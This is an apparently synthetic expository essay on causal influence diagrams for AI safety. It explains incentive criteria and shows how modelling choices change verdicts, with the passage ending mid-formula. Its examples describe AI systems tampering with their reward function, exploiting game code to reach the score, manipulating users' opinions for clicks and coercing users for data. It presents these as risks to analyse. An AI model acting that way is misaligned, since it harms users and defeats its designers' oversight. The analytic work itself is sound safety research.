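# How modelling choices change the verdicts of causal incentive analysis

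## How a causal influence diagram yields a verdict about an incentive

A causal influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. Nodes stand for the quantities that matter, arrows show which quantities influence which others, and special node types mark what an agent chooses and what it tries to maximise. Researchers in AI safety use these diagrams to ask whether an AI system with a given objective could gain by doing something its designers would object to, such as changing its users' opinions or interfering with the program that computes its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) trace the technique to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs and to the influence diagrams that Ronald Howard and James Matheson described for decision analysis in 1984. A recent example is *The Impossibility of Eliciting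 Latent Knowledge* (2026), which uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

An analyst can often reach a verdict from a causal influence diagram without any numbers. The analyst looks for a certain kind of path along the arrows, finds none, and reports that the system has no incentive to manipulate anyone. That is a strong conclusion to take from a diagram, and it depends on what the analyst assumed when drawing it. Identifying those assumptions first requires understanding exactly how the verdict follows from the graph.

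### The parts of a diagram

A content recommender from *Agent Incentives* (2021), the paper that set out the incentive concepts in their current form, makes a convenient running example. A social media platform keeps a rough model of a user's opinions. An algorithm consults that model and picks posts to show. The posts shift the user's opinions, and the number of clicks depends both on the posts and on the opinions the user now holds. The algorithm's objective is clicks. The graph has five nodes and six arrows:

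- original opinion → platform's model of the user
- original opinion → influenced opinion
- platform's model → posts
- posts → influenced opinion
- posts → clicks
- influenced opinion → clicks

Posts are a decision node because the algorithm chooses them. Clicks are a utility node, a number that the agent maximises (if a diagram has several utility nodes, the agent maximises their expected sum). The other three, including the user's opinion, are chance nodes, which some papers call "structure nodes". A fixed probabilistic rule, rather than an agent, sets the value of each.

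The arrows in a causal influence diagram never form a loop, and what an arrow means depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance or utility node is a causal claim, for example that changing the posts may change the user's opinion. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. The recommender sees only the platform's model of the user, so its choice can track the user's real opinion no more closely than the model does.

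A policy is a rule that tells the agent which option to take, or with what probability to take each option, for each thing it might observe. "Show political posts to anyone the model labels political" is a policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility, and a problem can have several optimal policies.

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) distinguish a graph from a model. A graph gives only the structure, while a model adds the possible values of each variable and the probabilities that relate it to its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The same graph fits infinitely many models, including some in which posts barely affect opinions and others in which they affect them strongly.

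An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. Making a user keen on cycling regardless of what they had read would be an intervention on the influenced opinion. It might change the user's clicks, but it would not change the posts already shown or the original opinion, because effects run only forwards along arrows. A soft intervention replaces the rule by which a variable responds to its parents, for example by making the user half as easy to sway.

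Influence only follows the arrows in a diagram, but information can also travel against them, which is why clicks are evidence about opinions. Pearl's d-separation test determines when information cannot travel between two variables, given a set of variables whose values are already known. The test checks every route between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known variable B blocks a route if it sits in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C). If two arrows collide at B (A → B ← C), the route is blocked unless B or something downstream of it is known. Two variables are d-separated when every route is blocked, and they are then statistically independent given the known variables, whatever probabilities are attached to the diagram. In the recommender, the platform's model d-separates the original opinion from the posts, so someone who knows what the model contains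 about a user learns nothing more about the choice of posts from the user's original opinion. This separation fails if they also know the influenced opinion, because the original opinion and the posts both affect it. For example, a user who is furious after a week of gardening posts was probably furious beforehand.

### When an agent has a control incentive

Safety arguments rely mostly on the concept of an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable X if its decision changes X and the change in X changes its utility. A precise definition has to isolate the effect that passes through X. For example, posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinion, and only the second effect should count when X is the user's opinion.

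Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, solve this with a nested counterfactual. They make every variable except the decision a deterministic function of its parents and a private noise term, so that one can rerun the same case with a single thing changed. Write $\mathcal{U}$ for total utility and $D$ for the decision. $X_d$ is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen $d$. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that would follow if X took that value while the agent's actual decision went on acting through every other route. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, one can find a situation $o$ that the agent might really face (observations with probability above zero) and an alternative decision $d$ for which the swap changes expected utility:

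$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid o\,] \neq 0.$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a plainer reading in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. They treat the agent as having two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it through everything else. The test is whether utility changes when the first copy is changed and the second is held fixed.

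In an invented example, a recommender chooses between a calm post, which leaves the user settled, and an inflammatory one, which leaves the user heated. The calm post itself draws 2 clicks and the inflammatory post 1. A heated user adds 6 clicks and a settled user adds 3. The recommender chooses the inflammatory post because it yields 1 + 6 = 7 clicks, while the calm post yields 2 + 3 = 5. If the recommender still showed the inflammatory post but the user had the opinion that the calm post would have produced, clicks would fall to 1 + 3 = 4. Since 4 differs from 7, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

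The definition requires only a difference, in either direction. If the inflammatory post instead draws 9 clicks by itself but leaves the user a little sick of the site, so that the user's opinion adds 1 click rather than 3, it still wins, 10 to 5. With the settled opinion swapped in, clicks would be 12. The condition holds again, although here the effect on opinion reduces the recommender's clicks and most people would call it a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask instead whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. On these numbers it would not, so the two tests can disagree about a particular model. On the graph they lead to the same condition, as Everitt and colleagues point out in the same post.

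A diagram with a single decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node $U$ ($D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$). The path may have any number of steps, and $X$ may itself be the utility node at the end.

In the recommender, the path posts → influenced opinion → clicks meets the condition, so the graph admits an incentive to control the influenced opinion. Clicks meet the condition trivially. The original opinion doesn't meet it because, although arrows lead from the original opinion to clicks, no path leads from the posts to the original opinion. Likewise, no path leads from the posts to the platform's model, because the model exists before the algorithm chooses and the diagram has only one round of choosing.

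Under this diagram, an incentive to manipulate the user's opinion is therefore possible. Carey and colleagues suggest that it might arise because a more emotional user may be easier to predict, and an algorithm that can predict its user gets more clicks. The incentive requires that posts shift opinions and that the shifted opinions affect the objective. A designer can do little about the first condition but can change the objective, for instance by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinion.

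### What a missing path proves, and what a path does not

A graph admits an incentive if at least one model built on that graph has it. The path condition is sound, meaning that if the path is missing, no model on the graph has the incentive. It is also complete, meaning that if the path exists, at least one model does. Equivalently, as Carey (2024) describes it in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a complete criterion rules out an incentive whenever the graph's structure alone is enough to do so.

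For soundness, suppose there is no directed path from the decision through X to utility. Then either the decision cannot affect X, so $X_d$ is just X, or X cannot affect utility, so changing X makes no difference. In both cases, the difference in the definition is zero. For completeness, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. In the recommender, opinion copies the post and clicks copy opinion. The only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. Replacing the opinion with the one that a choice of 0 would have produced lowers utility to 0. The model is not a realistic description of users, but completeness requires only one model in which the incentive exists.

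If the graph is right, a missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, including how persuasive the posts turn out to be. A path shows only that an incentive is possible. In the recommender example, suppose the user's opinion adds 3 clicks whether the user is heated or settled, while the calm post still draws 2 by itself and the inflammatory one 1. The calm post now wins, 5 to 4, and swapping in the heated opinion leaves clicks at 5. This model has no control incentive on opinion, though its graph is the same as that of the model that had one. Everitt and colleagues, writing on reward tampering, state the general rule that one can use a diagram to "assert the absence of instrumental goals, and never their presence". Safety claims based on these diagrams therefore depend on the analyst having been right to leave arrows out.

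Papers sometimes state that an agent has an incentive when they have proved only that the graph admits one. *MONA* (2025) is named after myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, a training method meant to stop an agent from setting up rewards for itself several steps ahead. The paper applies the path condition to diagrams of MONA and of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise the reward it collects over time. According to its theorem, a MONA agent taking an action has a control incentive on the current state and current rewards but not on later ones, while an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all of them. The claim that a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states holds for any numbers that fit the graph. The claim about the ordinary agent is worded just as firmly, but the proof shows only that the graph admits the incentive.

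A path probably tells an analyst more than that an incentive is possible. In their 2019 paper on single decisions, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical conditions can overestimate incentives. They also cite Christopher Meek's theorem on the parallel problem in d-separation, which shows that where a graph allows two variables to depend on each other, almost every choice of probabilities makes them do so. They expect a similar result to hold for incentives but do not prove one. Such a result would treat the model in which heated and settled users click equally often as an exception, because it relies on an exact balance. It would still not show how large an incentive is. Graphical analysis returns only yes or no, so an incentive worth one click in a million gets the same verdict as one that governs everything the recommender does.

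Every verdict also assumes a perfectly rational agent, because the definitions quantify over optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent. The definitions also assume that the agent reasons causally about its own actions. A weak recommender might never find the profitable manipulation, or might find it by trial and error without any concept of an opinion.

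### Response incentives and the value of control

A response incentive exists on a variable X when every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on X. The intervention happens after the agent has fixed its policy, so the agent cannot change the policy in response. Designers care about response incentives because they want some variables, such as an instruction to shut down, to affect what an agent does, and others, such as an applicant's race, to have no effect.

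The criterion for a response incentive on X has three parts. A directed path must run from X to something the agent observes (X itself may be that observation). A directed path must also run from the decision to a utility node. Finally, the observation must not be d-separated from that utility node, given the decision and the agent's other observations. This last condition excludes redundant information. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a fitness app that recommends a calorie intake after seeing the user's step count and an estimate of walking distance. The app computes the estimate from the step count alone, so it can ignore the estimate and still make an optimal recommendation. The graph that remains after deleting every such information link is called the minimal reduction.

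X has positive value of control if the agent could reach higher expected utility by also setting X, in addition to making its own decision. A graph admits positive value of control on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. The path need not start at the agent's decision, and Carey and colleagues object to the concept as a guide to behaviour for this reason. A chess program would always value its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no means of bringing it about. The control incentive adds the requirement that the agent can influence X.

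For the three chance nodes of the recommender, the criteria give these verdicts:

| Variable | Instrumental control incentive | Response incentive | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | ruled out | possible | possible |
| Platform's model of the user | ruled out | possible | possible |
| Influenced opinion | possible | ruled out | possible |

The recommender cannot respond to an influenced opinion because that opinion forms only after it has chosen the posts. It could benefit from controlling the platform's model, since a more accurate model would let it choose better posts, but it has no way to influence the model.

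"No way" here means no way in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with the Super Mario game environment, where someone showed that the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. An analyst who drew the game as its designers understood it would have left out any arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps score. Value of control on a supposedly unreachable variable is a warning of what the agent could exploit if such an arrow turned out to exist.

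All these concepts treat the rules that connect the variables as fixed. A mechanism variable adds such a rule to the graph as a node, which represents how an ordinary variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of the influenced opinion is how strongly this user reacts to posts. Because the posts are a decision, their mechanism is the recommender's policy. Setting the user's opinion to "heated" is an intervention on an ordinary variable, whereas making the user harder to sway is an intervention on a mechanism. Part of this idea appears in the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, which relates soft interventions to interventions on a "mapping variable" and describes adding an agent's policy to the graph as a parent of its decision. A mechanised graph, one that shows mechanism variables and the arrows between them, can represent one rule adapting to another, as when users learn what the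 recommender optimises and become warier of its posts. According to Everitt and colleagues, the single-decision criteria are safe to use when no other mechanism adapts to the intervention.

### What the modeller still decides

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) sets two requirements for an accurate diagram. In general, a directed path should lead from one variable to another exactly when an outside change to the first could affect the second. And if two variables are statistically dependent given a set of others, that set must not d-separate them in the graph. These are heavy constraints, according to the paper, but some choices "are usually still left to the modeler". These include merging or splitting variables, leaving some out, and choosing which parts of a system to treat as agents.

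*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) automates part of drawing the diagram by giving an algorithm that places the utility nodes. The algorithm creates a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, then draws arrows into that node from the variable and its direct effects. But it needs a causal graph as input, so someone must already have chosen the variables.

The recommender example leaves several modelling choices open. "Opinion" could be one node, separate nodes for mood, beliefs and habits, or left out. This choice affects both the verdict and its practical value, since Carey and colleagues warn that ruling out an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. The user could remain a chance node or become a second agent with decisions and utilities. Adding a second agent requires more than an ordinary influence diagram,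 which, as *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains, models the decisions of only one agent. The diagram could cover one round of posts or a thousand. An arrow could be missing, superfluous or backwards, and two graphs can fit the same probabilities but imply different incentives. The utility node could be labelled "clicks" when training rewarded something else. Everitt and colleagues suggest that when the structure is uncertain, an analyst can repeat the analysis for several candidate graphs, since each takes so little work. The analyst must then decide what to conclude if the graphs give different verdicts.

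## Merging, splitting and leaving out variables

An analyst drawing a causal influence diagram first has to decide which variables to include as nodes. For reward tampering, this choice determines whether the diagram can represent the problem.

### Reward tampering needs a node of its own

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe an agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The next state depends only on the current state and that action, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. In the corresponding diagram, arrows run from each action to the next state and from each state to its reward.

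The reward function doesn't vary in this picture. It is part of the rule that links states to rewards, or at most an unknown parameter that the agent cannot change. In a real system, though, something physical computes the reward, usually a program on a nearby computer. Suppose the agent can reach that program. If the analyst keeps the reward function fixed, the diagram has no arrow from the action to the reward function, so it rules out tampering only because the analyst left that possibility out. If the analyst treats the program as part of the environment's state, the path action → state → reward includes tampering, but every reinforcement learner has that path, including one that does what its designers hoped.

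In their comparison of safety proposals, Everitt and colleagues solve this by splitting the state into two nodes. $S_t$ holds the ordinary environment, and $\Theta^R_t$ is the reward parameter, which represents the reward function the system is actually running at time $t$. The reward is then $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$. The diagram now has two paths, action → reward parameter → reward and action → state → reward, and each can have its own verdict.

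The paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues illustrates what the split reveals with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in a goal area. One parameter sets the reward for each diamond there, and another sets the reward for each rock. At first, the program wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the parameters change to the intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two other squares flip the parameters between −1 and +1 whenever the agent stands on them. An optimal reinforcement learner sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

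According to the paper, tampering of this kind "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". Without an interpretation, the two parameter squares are like any others, and the agent is simply moving towards states with high reward. Someone has to specify which part of the world is the implemented reward function and which ways of changing it are legitimate. Everitt and colleagues record this as conditions on states and actions. In this example, the conditions are that the agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the parameter squares.

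Those conditions are not nodes or arrows. A visit to the user and a step on a parameter square both work through the same arrow, from the action to the reward parameter. So the split diagram can show that the agent may gain by influencing its reward function, but people must still judge which influence counts as tampering. (Whether the agent would change its future reward function or protect it depends on how it plans ahead.)

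### What merging does to a verdict

We can use the path condition to work out in general how merging changes a verdict. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes merging nodes A and B into one node M, which takes over every arrow into or out of either node, except that any arrow between A and B disappears. We assume that A and B are chance nodes, that M records the values of both, and that the new graph has no loops.

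When A and B are merged into M, every directed path in the detailed graph keeps all its arrows, except any arrow between A and B, which is no longer needed. A path from the decision through A to utility therefore becomes a path from the decision through M to utility. If the merged graph has no such path through M, the detailed graph has none through A or B, so ruling out a control incentive on M also rules one out on both A and B.

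Merging variables can also create paths, so a merged graph may allow an incentive that the detailed graph rules out. Suppose posts affect clicks directly and also affect a user's mood, which has no effect on clicks. The user's interests affect clicks, but posts do not change them. The detailed graph rules out a control incentive on either mood or interests. If the analyst merges the two into "user state", the graph contains the path posts → user state → clicks, which allows a control incentive on user state.

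Adding numbers to the example shows that this is a false alarm. Suppose a post about bicycles draws 5 clicks from a cyclist and 2 from anyone else, whatever their mood, and the recommender shows it to a cyclist. If we replace the user state with the one a different post would have produced, the mood changes but the interests don't, so the clicks stay at 5. This system therefore has no incentive to control the user state either. The merged graph cannot rule out such an incentive because it also fits systems in which clicks depend on mood.

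Merging variables can make the graph wrongly show a possible incentive on a variable that was not merged. If posts affect sleep and sleep affects mood, merging mood into "user state" creates the path posts → sleep → user state → clicks, and the recommender appears to have a possible incentive to keep people awake. An analyst can save work by starting with a coarse diagram, accepting its result wherever it rules out an incentive, and splitting only the nodes where an incentive is still possible.

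Merging variables can create a loop. If the original and influenced opinions become a single "opinion" variable, the recommender's graph runs opinion → platform's model → posts → opinion. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) describes the same problem with a careless camper who will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. With a single "forest fire" variable, camping and the fire depend on each other. Separate variables for fires in May and June remove the loop, as separate variables for the two opinions do in the recommender's graph.

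The guarantee also covers only control incentives. Response incentives and value of control depend on what the agent observes, which merging can misrepresent. Suppose the recommender sees the user's age but not the user's original opinion, and an analyst merges the two into a "user profile". The profile keeps the information link from age to posts, so the merged graph treats the opinion as observed too. The platform's model of the user then looks redundant, and the merged graph rules out both a response incentive and value of control on it. In the detailed graph both are possible, because the model is the algorithm's only evidence about the opinion, so merging an observed variable with a hidden one can wrongly rule them out.

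### Leaving a variable out

There is a correct way to remove a variable from a causal model, which is to marginalise it out: average over its values and connect its causes directly to its effects. In a chain posts → mood → opinion → clicks, marginalising mood gives

$$P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{posts}) = \sum_{\text{mood}} P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{mood})\,P(\text{mood} \mid \text{posts}).$$

If an inflammatory post angers 80% of users, and half of angry users harden their opinion while calm users never do, the post hardens opinion in 40% of users. Leaving out anger gives the graph posts → opinion → clicks. A single arrow replaces each route through anger, and no other arrows are added. The remaining variables therefore lie on the same paths as before, and their control verdicts do not change.

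An analyst who wants only to drop an uninteresting detail may instead delete mood together with its arrows. Nothing then connects posts to opinion, so the graph rules out an incentive on opinion that the full graph allows.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, prove that marginalising out variables preserves what a model predicts about interventions on the remaining ones if the dropped variables affect nothing else in the model, or if the model has no loops and nobody intervenes on the dropped variables. The second condition matters here because the test for a control incentive on mood involves intervening on mood. A diagram that leaves out mood can't show whether such an incentive exists, so an analyst who finds none there has no evidence that it is absent.

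Leaving out a common cause requires more care than leaving out a mediator. In reward modelling, a person gives feedback and the agent's reward comes from a model trained on that feedback. Everitt and colleagues omit the reward model from their diagram of this method but keep the person's preferences, because the preferences explain why separate pieces of feedback agree with one another. Rubenstein and colleagues can marginalise common causes only because they allow the noise terms of different variables to be correlated, whereas the incentive criteria assume that these terms are independent.

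Ignoring this gives a wrong verdict in the recommender example. If the analyst drops the original opinion, the posts are the only connection between the platform's model and the influenced opinion. The posts then d-separate the model from clicks, so the graph rules out a response incentive on the model. This falsely implies that the algorithm could do equally well without using the model.

### Informing a user and exploiting one

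Suppose a recommender shows a user an accurate report that a cycle lane has closed. The user changes their mind about the council and clicks on some route maps. Another recommender shows a misleading video that enrages the user, who then clicks on everything the council's opponents have posted. Both cases follow the path posts → opinion → clicks, and in both the analysis finds that an incentive to control opinion is possible.

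A verdict about manipulation requires a node that changes when someone is exploited but not when they are merely informed. An analyst might split the opinion node into two, "evidence the user has seen" and "agitation". If the designers then find an objective that does not depend on agitation, the new graph rules out an incentive on agitation but still allows one on evidence. With a single opinion node, the verdict would be the same for both the old and new objectives. However, the split is only as good as the analyst's theory of manipulation. An algorithm can also mislead people with a careful selection of true reports, which this graph would count as evidence.

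A similar gap remains in one of the designs that Everitt and colleagues propose against reward tampering. Their "direct learning" agent treats the intended reward function as unknown and learns about it from data the user provides. Under their assumptions, every directed path from the user's data to reward passes through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only reason to influence the data is then to make it more informative about what the user wants, so it has no motive to corrupt the data. But they point out that the agent could also get more information by forcefully interrogating the user. Their diagram has a node for the data but none for how the agent obtained it, so it doesn't distinguish asking politely from coercing.

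### The actor and the critic

Splitting nodes makes the analysis more precise in these examples. But *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a case in which the analysis finds an incentive in a coarser diagram but misses it in the more detailed one.

Actor-critic methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, have two components. The critic produces a list $Q$ of estimated rewards, one for each available action. The actor uses $Q$ to choose an action $A$. The action affects the state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The actor's objective is $Y = Q(A)$, the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's objective is $W = -(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when that estimate equals the actual reward.

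Kenton and colleagues report that in 2019 Christiano questioned whether incentive analysis was reliable, because of an apparently reasonable diagram of this system. The diagram treats the critic as the only agent, with $Q$ as its decision, $W$ as its utility and the actor's action as a chance node. The critic's decision reaches its utility by the path $Q \to Y \to W$. The state and the reward are not on that path, so the criterion rules out a control incentive on either.

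A diagram with the actor as a chance node doesn't show that the actor and critic together steer the state towards reward, as a single reward-maximising agent would. Suppose action $a$ leads to a reward of 1 and action $b$ to a reward of 3. The critic learns this and the actor picks $b$. If someone changes the environment so that $a$ leads to a reward of 5, the critic revises its estimates and the actor switches to $a$. The diagram leaves out this switch because it treats the actor's rule for choosing actions as fixed, but the actor adapts that rule to follow the critic.

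Kenton and colleagues correct the diagram by making the actor a second agent with its own utility, $Y$. The new diagram describes the system properly but doesn't produce the missing verdict, since the criterion for control incentives applies to a single agent. Analysing each agent separately doesn't help, because the actor's utility is not downstream of the state and the critic's decision has no path to the state, so the influence belongs to the two agents together. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an incentive concept for several agents would have to capture joint influence, and they leave developing one to others.

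The paper also gives a coarser diagram with only some of the variables and a single agent, whose action affects the state and, through it, the reward. It treats this diagram as also accurate, but less detailed. The path criterion now allows control incentives on the state and the reward, which matches intuition.

This is consistent with the rule that adding detail to a merged graph can only narrow down what that graph leaves possible, because the rule applies only when the decision and the utility stay fixed. The coarse diagram here has a different utility and a different agent, the actor and critic combined. An analyst who examines only the most detailed diagram could clear each component of a system and miss what the components do together.

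### What counts as a decision or a utility

Kenton and colleagues trace the problem to a more general fact, that a node's type depends on which other variables the modeller includes. By their definition, a system is an agent if it would adapt by switching to another policy when its actions came to have different effects. A variable is a decision if the rule behind it adapts in this way to something downstream. A variable is a utility if decisions adapt to changes in it even after the experimenter has cut off all its further effects. (They turn these tests into an algorithm for finding agents from experiments.)

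Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. Three modellers who include different variables get different labels:

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

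Each row is reasonable. If people measured temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint and the factory would make a different thermometer. When the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is the process that turns blueprints into instruments, which does not adapt to the scale. Leaving the blueprint out makes the mechanism whatever determines which thermometers exist, which does adapt to the scale.

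The labels change what a verdict means, since the thermometer is a means to correct readings in the first row and the end itself in the third. Kenton and colleagues note that when a modeller omits a utility node but keeps its parents, the parents are labelled as utilities instead. In the recommender, clicks are the utility and the influenced opinion is one of its parents. A modeller who left out clicks would therefore find that the algorithm pursues changed opinions for their own sake, whereas the fuller diagram shows that it may change opinions in order to get clicks. This matters in practice because changing how the platform counts clicks could remove that motive, but a diagram without clicks has no place for such a change.

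### Rules for choosing variables

There is no general theory of how to choose a model's variables, as Halpern and Pearl acknowledge in *Causes and Explanations* (2013). They give examples in which the verdict about what caused what depends on having the "right" variables. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the choice is partly subjective, although the world determines which equations are correct once the modeller has chosen. They think people can still criticise a choice by showing that the resulting model makes false or misleading predictions about interventions.

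Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include only variables that they know how to measure and set. Total cholesterol is the standard example of what goes wrong otherwise. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it increased the risk, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that total cholesterol combines LDL, which raises the risk, with HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines call this kind of intervention an ambiguous manipulation. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) describes it as setting the total without specifying how much each component contributes.

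A score for "strength of opinion" that adds conviction and agitation would also make the test for a control incentive ambiguous. The analyst has to work out how many clicks would follow if the score took the value that another post would have given it. If convinced and agitated users click at different rates, a score of 10 doesn't determine the answer, because the number of clicks depends on how much of the score comes from each.

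A modeller can defend such a variable by being strict about what counts as an intervention on it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers an interpretation on which a diet intervenes on total cholesterol alone only if it leaves the relationship between total cholesterol and heart disease unchanged. Any other diet also counts as an intervention on heart disease. The experiment can then no longer refute the model, but a doctor cannot tell whether the model covers a new diet until the diet's effect on heart disease is known. An analyst could protect a recommender diagram in the same way, by declaring that enraging posts count as interventions on both opinion and clicks, but the diagram would then be just as uninformative about the posts that matter.

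Variables must also be logically independent. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, one variable is whether Martha says "hello" and another is whether she says it loudly. Setting the first to no and the second to yes describes an impossible situation. Incentive tests change one variable while holding others fixed, so "supports the cycle lane" and "strongly supports the cycle lane" would be a bad pair of nodes for the same reason.

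The values of a single variable, by contrast, should exclude one another and cover every case. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If a modeller uses one variable for whose rock hits, with the values "Suzy's" and "Billy's", the model cannot represent both rocks hitting or both missing. It also shows no circumstances in which the breakage depends on Suzy's throw. Merging can therefore hide a dependence when the merged variable has too few values, which is why the earlier guarantee required M to record the values of both parts.

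Giving a variable too few values can also make the analysis wrongly rule out an incentive, even when no variables are merged. Suppose posts never change which side a user is on but make users more vehement, and vehement users click more. If the opinion node has only the values "for" and "against", posts have no effect on it. The analyst correctly draws no arrow from posts to opinion, the extra clicks appear as a direct effect of the posts, and the graph rules out an incentive on opinion.

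Halpern and Hitchcock suggest checking whether a verdict stops changing as the modeller adds variables. With only the two throws and the broken bottle in the model, both throws count as causes. Once the model also includes which rock hits, only Suzy's throw does. They observe that adding a variable along an existing route does not change verdicts, while adding one that opens a new route can, and they leave a full mathematical account to future research. For control incentives, the marginalisation argument provides part of that account, since adding back a mediator that was properly averaged out never changes the verdict on another variable. If a control verdict flips as the diagram grows, the analyst should look for a split node, a route missing from the smaller diagram, or a change in which nodes are decisions and utilities.

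### Causal abstraction and canonical diagrams

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse model and a detailed one agree. In the version by Rubenstein and colleagues, a function $\tau$ turns the detailed variables $X$ into the coarse variables $Y$, and a function $\omega$ matches each permitted intervention $i$ on the detailed model with one on the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation if

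$$P^{\,i}_{\tau(X)} = P_Y^{\,\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every permitted } i.$$

Intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as summarising first and then making the matching intervention. Every coarse intervention must have a detailed counterpart. The matching must also preserve order, so that if one detailed intervention extends another, its coarse version extends the other's coarse version.

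The condition can show when an average is a legitimate variable. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, a modeller can replace a group of causes by their average and a group of effects by theirs if every cause has the same total effect on the group of effects. Cholesterol doesn't meet this requirement because LDL and HDL change the risk in opposite directions. A score that averages a user's answers to twenty opinion questions would meet it only if each answer had the same effect on clicks, at least in a linear model.

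Exact transformation is still not enough for incentive analysis. It covers the probabilities that follow an intervention, but a control incentive is defined by a counterfactual, and Rubenstein and colleagues leave counterfactual reasoning for later work. Whether a transformation is exact also depends on which interventions are permitted, and permitting more can make it inexact. Finally, two models can match exactly while their graphs give different verdicts. For example, a single "user state" variable that records both mood and interests loses no information, and the match is exact if interventions always set the two together. But the merged graph allows an incentive that the detailed graph rules out.

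Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed a stricter notion, constructive abstraction, in which each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of detailed variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) also characterises when the mechanisms of the coarse and detailed models correspond. This is closer to what an incentive analyst needs, because arrows in a diagram depict mechanisms. But user state passes this kind of test too, since it summarises one group of variables and its mechanism combines their mechanisms. Abstraction theory gives grounds for rejecting a bad summary, such as total cholesterol, but not for choosing among good ones. Rubenstein and colleagues state that they have no criterion for that choice.

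Olav Vassend's *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* comes nearest to a rule for what a modeller must include. Its algorithm, which places the utility nodes for a given causal graph, requires the graph to be "value sufficient", meaning that whenever two variables in the graph share an effect, the graph contains that effect. For example, someone who learns that orange juice and a medicine interact to cause a nasty side effect should add the side effect to the graph and reconsider how good it is to drink the juice.

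In the recommender example, this rule requires a modeller who includes posts and the original opinion to include the influenced opinion too, because both affect it. The influenced opinion is also the variable that a safety analyst most wants to see. But the rule doesn't require a node for mood if posts are the only variable in the graph that affects mood, and it doesn't settle whether mood and interests should be one node or two. Vassend expects modellers to start with the variables that seem relevant and to add a shared effect if they discover that an important one is missing. The resulting diagram is canonical only relative to that starting list, so a modeller who never thought of mood can get a canonical diagram without it.

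## Treating the human as a chance node or as a strategic agent

An analyst who includes a person's opinion or choice in a diagram must decide what type of node to make it. The recommender diagram makes the user's opinion a chance node, so the user reacts to each post by a fixed rule that the algorithm can learn and exploit. The analyst could instead make the user a second agent, with a goal and a policy that may change when the algorithm's policy changes. The two diagrams can share every arrow relevant to the algorithm and still lead to different conclusions about whether the algorithm benefits from manipulating the user.

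### From a fixed response to a causal game

To model a person as a chance node, the analyst specifies the probability of each response given what the person sees. These probabilities are part of the AI's environment and stay the same whichever policy the AI adopts. The AI optimises its policy against them. The diagram has only one agent, so the path condition applies.

To draw the person as an agent, the analyst turns the response into a decision node, which makes the arrows into it information links. The analyst also adds a utility node for what the person cares about and leaves the response rule open, because the person will choose it. The result is a causal game. In the definition that Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) give in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, a causal game becomes an ordinary causal model as soon as every agent has a policy. If $\pi$ stands for all the policies together,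 the probability of a full set of values $v$ is

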